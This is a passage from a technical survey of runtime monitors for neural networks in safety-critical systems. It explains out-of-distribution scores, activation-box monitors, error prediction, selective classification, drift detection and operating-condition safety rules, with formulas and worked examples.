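Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this idea in SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars. They train the autoencoder on camera frames from normal driving and measure the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original image $x$ and the rebuilt image $x'$:

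$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{WHC} \sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left(x_{c,i,j} - x'_{c,i,j}\right)^2$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height in pixels and $C$ is the number of colour channels. In some versions the network predicts the current frame from only the previous few, so an unexpected movement can also raise the error.

They fit a gamma distribution, which describes positive quantities with a long right tail, to the errors from normal driving. They then set the threshold so that an error drawn from this distribution would exceed it with a small probability, such as 1 in 10,000. At ten frames a second, that would mean one false alarm about every 17 minutes on average. The gamma distribution follows from assuming that individual pixel errors are normally distributed, which is only approximately true. The false-alarm rate also holds only while conditions stay like those in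 the normal driving data.

In one simulated drive, the error was low in sunshine, rose moderately in light rain and crossed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road. *MarMot* (2023) proposes another monitor for driving systems and uses SelfOracle as a baseline.

### Distance from the training features

Other monitors compare the network's activations instead of the pixels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start with the features, meaning the activations in the layer just before the logits. Write $h(x)$ for the list of features that input $x$ produces. For each class $c$, they average the features of its training images to find a centre $\hat{\mu}_c$. They also compute a covariance matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$, shared by all classes, which records how much each feature varies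 around the class centres and which features vary together. The confidence score is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(h(x) - \hat{\mu}_c\right)^{\top} \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} \left(h(x) - \hat{\mu}_c\right)$$

The part after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input is from a class centre relative to the usual spread in that direction. Taking the maximum selects the nearest centre. The monitor rejects the output if $M(x)$ is below a threshold.

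For example, suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If an input puts both features 1.5 above the class centre, its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.5. If it puts one feature 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, the squared distance is 22.5, although the straight-line distance from the centre is the same. The second distance is larger because the combination of values is unusual, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

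Lee and colleagues justify the formula with a link to softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share the same covariance, the class probabilities have the softmax form. This doesn't prove that a softmax classifier has Gaussian features, since other distributions can lead to the same form. But when Lee and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the nearest centre, they got about the same accuracy as the original classifier.

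The full method also changes each input slightly to raise its score, which helps to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and combines scores from several layers. Lee and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar data and pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar data. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, the basic formula rejected 55% of the house numbers and the full method rejected 96%.

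The additions can make the method less attractive if they rely on OOD images, which a builder may not have. According to *Igeood* (2022), the step that sets each layer's weight uses a mixture of familiar and OOD images. Lee and colleagues, however, report that tuning on training data alone works about as well.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignores the classes detected OOD images as well as the original did. This suggests that the score measures something other than the network's confidence in its classification.

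### Patterns of active units

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records only whether each unit is on (above zero) or off. With three units, an image might produce the pattern 001. For each class, the builder stores the patterns of the training images that the network classified correctly. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the new image's pattern isn't among those stored for the predicted class.

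A layer of 40 units has about a trillion possible patterns. Cheng and colleagues store the observed ones compactly in a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks one unit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. A lookup takes at most one step per unit, however many patterns the diagram holds. In practice the diagrams become too large beyond about 200 units, so in bigger layers the monitor checks only the units with the most influence on the output. Cheng and colleagues' 2023 tutorial describes later work that instead compares the new pattern with all the stored ones in parallel on a graphics processor.

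Even a large training set can produce only a tiny fraction of a trillion patterns, so exact matching raises many false alarms. The builder can loosen the monitor so that it accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ units. With $\gamma = 1$, storing 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. In a 40-unit layer with $\gamma = 2$, each stored pattern admits 821 patterns, including itself.

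On handwritten digits, exact matching rejected 7.7% of the validation images, while $\gamma = 2$ rejected only 0.6%. Network errors made up 32% of the looser monitor's rejections, compared with 11% for exact matching. But the figures imply that the looser monitor caught only about 16% of the network's errors, while exact matching caught about 69%.

### Boxes around the activations

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor also uses the size of each activation. For every class and every watched unit, it stores the smallest and largest values that correctly classified training images produced. The ranges for each class form a box, and the monitor accepts an output only if all the watched activations fall inside the box for the predicted class.

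In their two-unit example, four training images of one class, which we can call A, produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box is therefore

$$[0.30,\ 0.52] \times [0.45,\ 0.51]$$

Suppose the network assigns class A to a new image with activations (0.45, 0.50). Both values are in range, so the monitor accepts the output. If the activations were (0.20, 0.40), both would be out of range and the monitor would reject the output.

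Now suppose there is a fifth training image of class A that the network misclassified, with activations (0.03, 0.31). If the builder includes it, the box has to stretch to

$$[0.03,\ 0.52] \times [0.31,\ 0.51]$$

Its area grows more than sevenfold, from 0.0132 to 0.098. The monitor would now accept (0.20, 0.40), which lies in the empty space between the stray point and the other four.

Guérin and colleagues measured this effect. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these images often had activations far from the rest of their class. They built box monitors with and without the misclassified training images and tested, in 54 combinations of network and test data, how well each detected the network's errors. Removing the misclassified images raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision rounded to 0.68 in both cases, but a statistical test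 found a slight fall. The gain in recall was small but consistent across the combinations, and it takes little work to obtain.

A box can contain a lot of empty space even without stray points. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five points. Three have a first value of 0.1 or 0.2 and a second value between 0.5 and 1.0. The other two have a first value of 0.6 or 1.0 and a second value of 0.2 or 0.3. One box around all five has an area of 0.72, but separate boxes around the two groups have a total area of 0.09. Henzinger and colleagues also group points this way, using a standard clustering algorithm.

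Wu and colleagues build separate boxes for the misclassified images. Their monitor accepts an output if its activations fall only in the boxes for correct answers. If they also fall in a box for wrong answers, the monitor marks the output as uncertain. It rejects everything else.

Small training sets make false alarms more likely. Suppose a class has $n$ training images, all in one box, and a new image comes from the same source. For any given unit, the chance that the new image has the lowest or highest activation of all $n + 1$ images is at most $2/(n+1)$. With 6,000 images per class and 40 units, as in the last hidden layer of Henzinger and colleagues' digit network, at most 1.3% of new images should fall outside the box. Their traffic-sign network had about 910 images per class and 84 units, so the limit is about 18%. Real rates can be higher because the network was fitted to the training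 images. Henzinger and colleagues found that they had too little traffic-sign data and enlarged those boxes by 10%.

### What the guarantee covers

Pattern and box monitors come from formal methods, a branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Their designers offer a guarantee that the statistical monitors lack. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a box monitor never rejects an input used to construct it, because the box's limits are the smallest and largest recorded values. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka similarly point out that if their monitor reports an unseen pattern, the training data didn't contain it.

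They argue that this makes a monitor easier to certify because the guarantee doesn't depend on any probability, and a probability estimated on a test set may not hold on real roads. The guarantee also doesn't require the activations to follow a Gaussian or any other distribution. By contrast, a Mahalanobis monitor with a threshold that accepts 95% of the training data rejects one training image in twenty.

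However, the guarantee does not concern the network's errors, and a monitor that accepted every input would also satisfy it. A box contains infinitely many points that no training image produced, and the network could be wrong at any of them. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a novelty can fall inside a box and suggest running a second kind of detector alongside the monitor. An alarm shows only that the activations are new, and the network may still have the right answer. If the builder leaves out misclassified training images to improve recall, the guarantee no longer covers those images.

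Henzinger and colleagues also prove that if a box has converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge it, every rejected answer is wrong. But no finite set of images can show that a box has converged, and even a converged box can accept wrong answers.

Engineers can prove a more useful guarantee if they can define a dangerous output in advance. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes using verification software to check whether any activations inside the box could make the remaining layers produce that output. If none can, the network will never produce it on an input the monitor accepts. This method could rule out a steering command beyond a fixed limit, but not a missed pedestrian, because "no pedestrian" is the right output when the road is empty.

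### ODIN and the energy score

ODIN and the energy score use the logits, so they need no stored record of the training activations. Liang and colleagues designed ODIN to improve on the maximum softmax probability in two ways. First, it divides every logit $z_i$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$S_i(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature can change which of two images looks more suspect. Suppose one image has logits of 12, 8 and 0 and another has 10, 5 and 5. At $T = 1$, their top probabilities are 0.982 and 0.987, so the first looks slightly more suspect. At $T = 10$, they are 0.51 and 0.45, so the second does. At low temperatures the score depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits, while at high temperatures the gaps between the largest logit and all the others matter.

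Second, ODIN adjusts the image to make the network more confident:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log \max_i S_i(x; T)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign attack in reverse, because the changes raise the top probability. Liang and colleagues found that the changes tend to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. The monitor computes the score for the adjusted image and rejects the output if the score is too low.

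To choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset and tried a range of settings on them. They report that the choice of unfamiliar images made little difference, but Lee and colleagues object that builders often have no such images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modifies the procedure so that builders can choose $\varepsilon$ without unfamiliar images.

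Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a simpler score that also combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i(x)/T}$$

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the monitor uses $-E(x)$ as the confidence score and rejects the output when the score falls below a threshold. With $T = 1$, the threshold is the only thing to tune, and the builder can set it using familiar data alone.

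Energy reflects the overall size of the logits, whereas softmax depends only on the differences between them. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same top probability (67%) as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but their negative energies are 2.4 and 12.4. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. They explain that training tends to lower the energy of the training data because it raises the logit of the correct class.

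That doesn't guarantee high energy everywhere else. Hein and colleagues showed that the gap between the top logit and the others usually keeps growing as an input moves far from the training data. If the gap grows because the top logit rises, the negative energy rises too, and the monitor becomes more likely to accept a very strange input. In Liu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test, using energy reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 51% to 33%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

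### Which methods are still in use

Most of these methods date from 2017 to 2021, and several now serve as baselines or as parts of newer monitors. *TriScore* (October 2026) keeps the energy formula but first subtracts each logit's average value on familiar data, because some classes tend to get high logits whatever the image shows. It then combines the result with two other signals. In their 2026 runway study, Dario and colleagues used a box monitor, built only from correct detections, together with the limits on simple image properties. Their review of current methods also includes autoencoders, Mahalanobis distance, ODIN and energy. Azeem and colleagues' software library offers 19 monitors for comparison, including the box, Mahalanobis, ODIN and energy methods.

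Dario and colleagues no longer classify most of these as OOD monitors. They reserve that name for monitors that use only the input or other data about the scene. An unusual activation might come from an unusual input, but it might also mean that the network has mishandled an ordinary one, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases. They therefore group the box, Mahalanobis, ODIN and energy methods with monitors that detect the network's own failures, and argue that researchers should test whether these methods catch wrong answers.

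## The view that monitors should predict the network's errors

An unfamiliar input does no harm if the network still gets it right. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should therefore aim at the errors themselves. They define the scope of a network $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An input $x$ is out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the network's output differs from the right answer, $\Omega(x)$. A perfect monitor would reject the network's output on every OMS input and accept it on all others.

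The errors a monitor should predict depend on the network. Two networks trained on the same photographs will probably make different mistakes, so a perfect monitor for one would mispredict the other's errors. The errors also change whenever engineers retrain the network. An update might fix errors on night scenes and introduce a few on bridges, and a monitor fitted to the old version would then reject good outputs on night scenes and accept bad ones on bridges.

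Anyone with labelled images can measure success by this standard by running the network, comparing its answers with the labels and counting how many of the errors the monitor rejected. Unfamiliarity is harder to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Those figures do not show when the images became out-of-distribution, but the labels show which answers were wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that much research on unfamiliar inputs aims to catch a classifier's failures but instead tests whether the method can recognise images from another dataset.

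*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses almost the same name for a different test, in which an input is out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final stage relies on. A monitor can check this in use, without access to the right answer. But passing the test doesn't guarantee a correct output, because a network could represent all the right features and still slightly misplace the runway.

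### Answering only above a threshold

A selective classifier is a network that gives an answer when its confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) traces the idea to Chow, whose 1957 work on character recognition looked for the best threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs $d$, and the network's answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of $1 - p$, so it pays to accept when

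$$p \geq 1 - d$$

If an unnecessary stop is one twentieth as bad as an error, the system should accept only answers that are at least 95% likely to be right.

The rule needs a penalty for rejections and a reliable $p$, which the softmax output often isn't. El-Yaniv and Wiener objected that the penalty is often hard to set, and studied the trade-off between risk (the error rate among accepted answers) and coverage (the share of inputs accepted). *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lets the builder choose a tolerable risk instead of a penalty. Its algorithm looks for a threshold that keeps the risk below that level with high probability. The guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the data used to set the threshold, so it could fail in fog if that data contained no fog.

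### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Suppose a network classifies ten images and gets two wrong. The table lists all ten in decreasing order of the network's confidence and shows what happens as the threshold drops to admit one more image at a time.

| Images accepted | Confidence of the latest | Latest answer | Errors accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0 | 0 |
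| 3 | 0.96 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | wrong | 1 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 1 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 1 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.71 | right | 1 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.62 | wrong | 2 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.55 | right | 2 | 2/10 = 0.200 |

The last column, plotted against the share of images accepted, is the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all the thresholds. If $e_k$ is the number of errors among the $k$ most confident answers,

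$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e_k}{k}$$

which is 0.106 here. Lower is better. A score that ordered the images at random would average 0.2, the network's overall error rate. A perfect score would put both errors last, for an AURC of 0.031. It can't reach zero, because a system that accepts all ten images has to accept the errors too.

Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC to AUROC because some monitoring methods change the network itself. Suppose one of these methods makes the network get the tenth image wrong as well. The new error is easy to detect because it has the lowest confidence of all, so the AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.86, even though the network has become worse and the monitor orders the other nine images no better than before. The AURC rises from 0.106 to 0.116, which correctly indicates a worse result because lower values are better.

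The difference between a real score and the perfect one, 0.075 in the original example, is how much a better ordering could gain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace this gap to ambiguous images, networks that are too simple for the task, and scores that put the answers in the wrong order. Small test sets, imperfect training and changes in the data add to it. In their tests, the gap widened as image corruption became more severe.

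Their analysis also explains why better calibration may not help. Squaring every confidence in the table would change all the numbers in the second column but none in the last, because the answers would stay in the same order. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, can change the order a little. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that it brought confidence much closer to accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged. To narrow the gap, a monitor needs a score that ranks the answers differently.

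### Dropout and ensembles

One source of a new ordering is to answer the same question several times. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Engineers normally stop using it once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so each run of an image uses a slightly different version of the network. Jaeger and colleagues ran each image 50 times. The monitor averages the softmax outputs of the $T$ runs,

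$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{(t)}$$

and uses the largest value in $\bar{p}$ as the confidence score. It can also use the entropy, $H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_i \bar{p}_i \log_2 \bar{p}_i$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

Averaging the runs' probabilities can hide whether the runs disagree. Suppose two runs on one image give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that it shows a car, while two runs on another image both give 0.5. With two classes, both images have an average of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. But if the monitor computes the entropy of each run before averaging, it gets 0.47 bits for the first image and 1 bit for the second. Disagreement between runs suggests that training didn't settle how to treat the image, while probabilities near 0.5 in every run suggest that the image itself is ambiguous.

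An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. Rabanser and Papernot used five, and averaging their outputs narrowed the gap on CIFAR-100 more than any other method they tried. This takes five times the training and computing of a single network. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, reduced the computing by using an ensemble that shared everything except the last layer. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.854, against 0.851 for a single network. Perhaps the five versions were too alike because they all used the same features.

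### Learning to predict errors

A builder can also train a second program on the network's past successes and failures. ConfidNet, one of the methods that Jaeger and colleagues compare, adds an extension to the classifier and trains the extension to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Suppose the classifier gives 0.90 to "truck" and 0.08 to "car", and the object is a car. The maximum softmax probability is 0.90, so the prediction looks safe, but the true-class probability is only 0.08. The true-class probability is below one half whenever the classifier is wrong. The builder can compute it during training, when the labels are available, but the extension has to estimate it after deployment.

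The extension needs examples of errors, but a well-trained network makes few on its training data. Held-out images supply more, but only from conditions that the people collecting the data thought to include. None of these methods has made the simple baseline, the maximum softmax probability, obsolete. It performed best overall in FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues.

### Small changes and consistency checks

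If a network's prediction is correct, it should stay the same when the image is changed in a harmless way. Kalita and Singh tested this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Their score combines the share of changed copies that keep the original label with how much the top probability changes. On clean images, it detected errors less well than the softmax score (for one group of networks, the average AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for softmax), and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

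They explain the result with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the margin between the two largest logits and $\Delta$ the list of changes in the logits when the image changes. The label can flip only if

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the length of $\Delta$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a margin of 4, for example, the logits have to move by at least 2.8. Flips therefore happen mostly on images with small margins, and the monitor can read the margin from a single run. Agreement would add something if wrong answers moved further than right answers with the same margin. On clean images they didn't: among images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

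On noisy CIFAR-10 images, however, a check that used only the blurred copy reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. But a deployed monitor must also determine when to rely on this check. Kalita and Singh trained a program on other kinds of corruption to combine the agreement and confidence scores. When they tested it on noise, including the agreement scores improved its AUROC by only 0.002.

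Other consistency checks use knowledge of the scene. A pedestrian can't vanish for a tenth of a second, a truck can't turn into a bicycle between frames, and a car on the road ahead can't fill a tall, thin box. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that look for such flickering objects, changing labels and implausible boxes. To detect flicker, a monitor can match the boxes in successive frames by their overlap and flag an object that appears, disappears and reappears. This raises the alarm only after the object returns. A monitor could raise it sooner by flagging every disappearance, but it would then raise false alarms when objects really leave the view. These checks need little computing and no examples of failure, but someone has to write the rules for each application.

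### Detecting failure in a stream without labels

Sometimes engineers mainly need to know whether a network has become less reliable since they released it. Labels would show this, but they may be expensive or arrive too late. A hospital that predicts which patients will die within 14 days has to wait up to two weeks to check each prediction. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called D3M that uses disagreement instead of labels.

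They begin by training a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over logits. Drawing from this distribution gives many alternative sets of answers, all broadly compatible with the training data. Next they take a batch of $m$ held-out inputs like the training data and draw $K$ alternatives. For each alternative $k$ they count how often its answers $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ differ from the network's main answers $\bar{y}_i$, and they keep the largest rate:

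$$\phi = \max_{k} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\right]$$

The term in bold is 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree. Repeating this for many batches and storing the results shows how large $\phi$ normally gets. After release, the monitor computes $\phi$ for each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the stored values. For example, if 90% of the stored batches of 50 had a largest disagreement of 8 or less, a new batch with 13 would trigger the alarm. If nothing has changed, about one batch in ten triggers it by chance.

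The alternatives give the same answer where the training data determines the answer, and may differ elsewhere. If the inputs shift into a region where the alternatives differ, that is a warning that the network's answers there have little support. The monitor should raise few alarms where they agree, even if the inputs look new.

D3M raised an alarm for 89% of batches of 10 tissue images and 99% of batches of 50 when the images came from a hospital outside the training data, where cancer detection was known to get worse. On a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test set, it raised an alarm for 40% of batches of 10 and 74% of batches of 50. Results on heart-disease records varied widely from run to run. In a larger hospital dataset, a network trained on patients from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on adults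 aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

They also prove that an idealised two-class version works, provided that the rule linking inputs to right answers stays the same and the inputs don't shift too far. If doctors changed the definition of a disease, for example, the alternatives might keep agreeing with the main network while all of them were wrong. The proof also doesn't cover cases where the alternatives already disagree with the main network as much on the old data as on the new. The method then detects a real decline about as rarely as it raises a false alarm, though a more accurate network makes this less likely. Even when the method works, an alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which outputs to reject.

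### Is detecting an error as hard as avoiding it?

The main objection to this view is that a program able to recognise every wrong answer could also give the right one. This is strictly true when there are only two classes. Suppose a network labels each image "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and a perfect monitor rejects exactly the wrong labels. Flipping every rejected label would produce a perfect classifier, so nobody can build a perfect monitor for the task unless they can also build a perfect classifier for it.

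The argument is weaker for an imperfect monitor. After flipping, the remaining errors are the ones the monitor accepted, plus the right answers it rejected. As shares of all inputs, these are the residual hazard (RH) and the availability cost (AC). Before flipping, the error rate was the safety gain (SG) plus the residual hazard. Flipping therefore helps only if

$$RH + AC < SG + RH, \quad \text{that is,} \quad AC < SG$$

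This means more than half of the rejections must be errors. The example monitor in the first section caught 60 of the 100 errors in 1,000 images and rejected 90 correct outputs. With two classes, flipping its rejections would raise the error rate from 10% to 13%, so the monitor doesn't contain a better classifier, even though it removes most of the errors.

Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove a related result about learned error predictors. A network's probabilities imply an estimate of its own loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction will be. A second program can predict the loss better from the input if and only if the network is badly calibrated on some recognisable group of inputs. Finding such a program is in effect as hard as finding such a group. For example, a network might be 95% confident on scenes at dusk but right only 80%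 of the time. An error predictor could exploit this, but engineers who found the same pattern could also correct the network's confidence.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a version of the objection for deliberate attacks with any number of classes. Call a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and if it labels correctly or rejects every altered image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never abstains and resists attacks up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

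1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other image $x'$ first, but then

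$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images. So $x'$ lies within the range where the detector either rejects or is right. It didn't reject $x'$, so its label is correct.

Conversely, a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be used to build a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of one that the classifier labels differently. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

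Tramèr uses the construction to check whether claims are plausible, not as a practical classifier, because searching every nearby image would take far too much computing. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at one distance would imply a classifier with 90% at half that distance, where the best known classifier at the time reached about 79%. Extra computing had not closed such gaps, and the evidence pointed to a shortage of training data. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Researchers have since defeated many published detectors of adversarial inputs.

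### What a monitor can still do

With many classes, rejecting an answer takes less information than correcting it. After a perfect monitor rejects a 100-class network's answer, 99 candidates remain. The runway detector has only one class, but a rejected box could have countless replacements. This argument wouldn't work for a monitor that could judge any proposed label, because a program could try all 100 until the monitor accepted one. But most monitors judge only their own network's answer. The argument also doesn't rebut Tramèr's proof, which uses a construction that searches through images instead of labels. That proof concerns worst-case changes within a fixed distance, though, so it doesn't limit the detection of fog or ordinary errors.

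A monitor may also have information that the network lacks, such as distances from a laser scanner. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied networks that recognise human actions from several kinds of input. Combining two kinds made errors easier to detect. A combined prediction that was less confident than a prediction from one input alone was also a warning sign. This happened more often on wrong answers, probably because the inputs conflicted. The second input was usually optical flow, the pattern of movement between video frames. Software can compute this from the video itself, so the results are stronger evidence for processing the same data in a second way than for adding a second sensor.

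Finally, a monitor can be useful without being close to perfect. Dario and colleagues' box monitor rejected 10.6% of the runway images. It caught errors on 4.0% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 2.1%. Checking simple image properties against limits, which they also tried, caught 4.1% but rejected more than twice as many correct outputs. Even so, the box monitor lowered the error rate among accepted outputs only from 20% to 18%.

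On corrupted images, the box monitor could be worse than useless. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, but only 36% of the outputs that the monitor rejected were wrong, compared with 89% of those it accepted. The monitor examines the activations behind each box that the detector draws, and it probably accepted so many errors because the noise often hid the runway completely, leaving no box to examine.

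## The view that monitors should guard operating conditions and the whole system

A network can be wrong without endangering anyone. If a car's network fails to detect a van parked behind a crash barrier, the car still drives past safely. Safety engineers and regulators therefore start by working out how the machine could hurt someone. They then write rules that would prevent that harm and build monitors that check those rules while the machine runs. The rules concern things like speed, weather and distance from obstacles, so the monitor may not need the network's activations or confidence.

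People can also understand such rules. A certification authority can ask why an aircraft's bank angle must stay below ten degrees, propose eight instead, and test whether the software enforces the limit. It could not debate a threshold of 7 on an energy score in the same way, because that number has no physical meaning. Ferreira and colleagues add that conventional safety monitors are simple by design, because a simple program is easier to make reliable.

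### Checking the declared conditions

A monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) compares measured conditions with declared limits. If $c_1, \dots, c_k$ are the measurements and $[l_i, u_i]$ is the permitted range for each, then

$$m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i < l_i \text{ or } c_i > u_i \text{ for any } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Engineers set the limits of an operational design domain (ODD) according to what the system is for. The limits on brightness and other image properties, described earlier, have the same form but come from the training images. The measurements checked against ODD limits can also come from separate instruments, such as a satellite receiver for position or a gyroscope for bank angle, which keep working when something blinds the camera.

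A monitor can predict some visual conditions without an image. The date, time and position of a car determine where the sun is, and the car's heading shows whether its camera faces that way. Suppose the ODD excludes driving within 20 degrees of the sun's direction when the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. A car heading due west on a clear evening could be outside these limits before glare reached its camera. The rule would also reject good outputs on a cloudy evening, unless a light sensor showed no glare. Fog and dust can't be predicted this way, so the monitor would have to measure visibility directly.

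An ODD monitor can't catch errors within the ODD's limits. The truck that overturned in Taiwan lay on a highway in clear daylight, so the scene would have satisfied rules on weather and light. The runway monitor that Dario and colleagues built checks only the aircraft's position and angle, and an ordinary detection error on a normal approach doesn't affect either one.

### From a hazard to a rule

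To guard against harm inside the ODD, engineers need rules about what the machine does. Ferreira and colleagues describe how Machin and colleagues obtained such rules for robots using HAZOP-UML. In this method, analysts go through a diagram of the system's tasks and ask what would happen if each step went wrong, for example by happening too late or not at all. From the answers, they write safety objectives in ordinary language, such as "the robot platform must not collide with a human". Engineers then turn each one into a condition that the monitor can compute from its measurements.

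For a mobile robot with a laser scanner, the condition compares the braking distance with the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle. If the robot moves at speed $v$, takes time $t_r$ to react and then slows at a constant rate $a$, it can stop in time when

$$d > v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels 0.3 metres before it reacts and another 1.125 metres while braking. The monitor should therefore trigger a stop before an obstacle comes within 1.425 metres.

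The formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. The robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.7 metres in that time, so the safe distance is about 4.1 metres. A wet floor that halved the deceleration would increase it further. An inspector who reads the rule can spot both assumptions and ask the engineers to justify them.

Under this rule, the robot stops for a person or a cardboard box, however its neural network classifies them, so it doesn't need to recognise people.

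### Handing over to a simpler controller

Stopping is one possible response to a rule that is about to fail. In the general pattern, called run-time assurance, a complex controller normally runs the machine. This controller may be or include a neural network. When a safety limit is near, a monitor hands control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified thoroughly. Engineers can then use a complex controller they can't fully verify, because the safety case depends on the backup and the monitor.

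The monitor has to switch early enough. A car three metres from a wall at 50 kilometres per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The useful boundary encloses the states from which the machine can still stay safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a set of this kind, called a control invariant set. If $x$ is the state of the machine, $u$ a command and $f(x, u)$ the state that follows, the set $R$ must satisfy

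$$R \subseteq \text{Safe} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{for every } x \in R \text{ there is a } u \text{ such that } f(x,u) \in R$$

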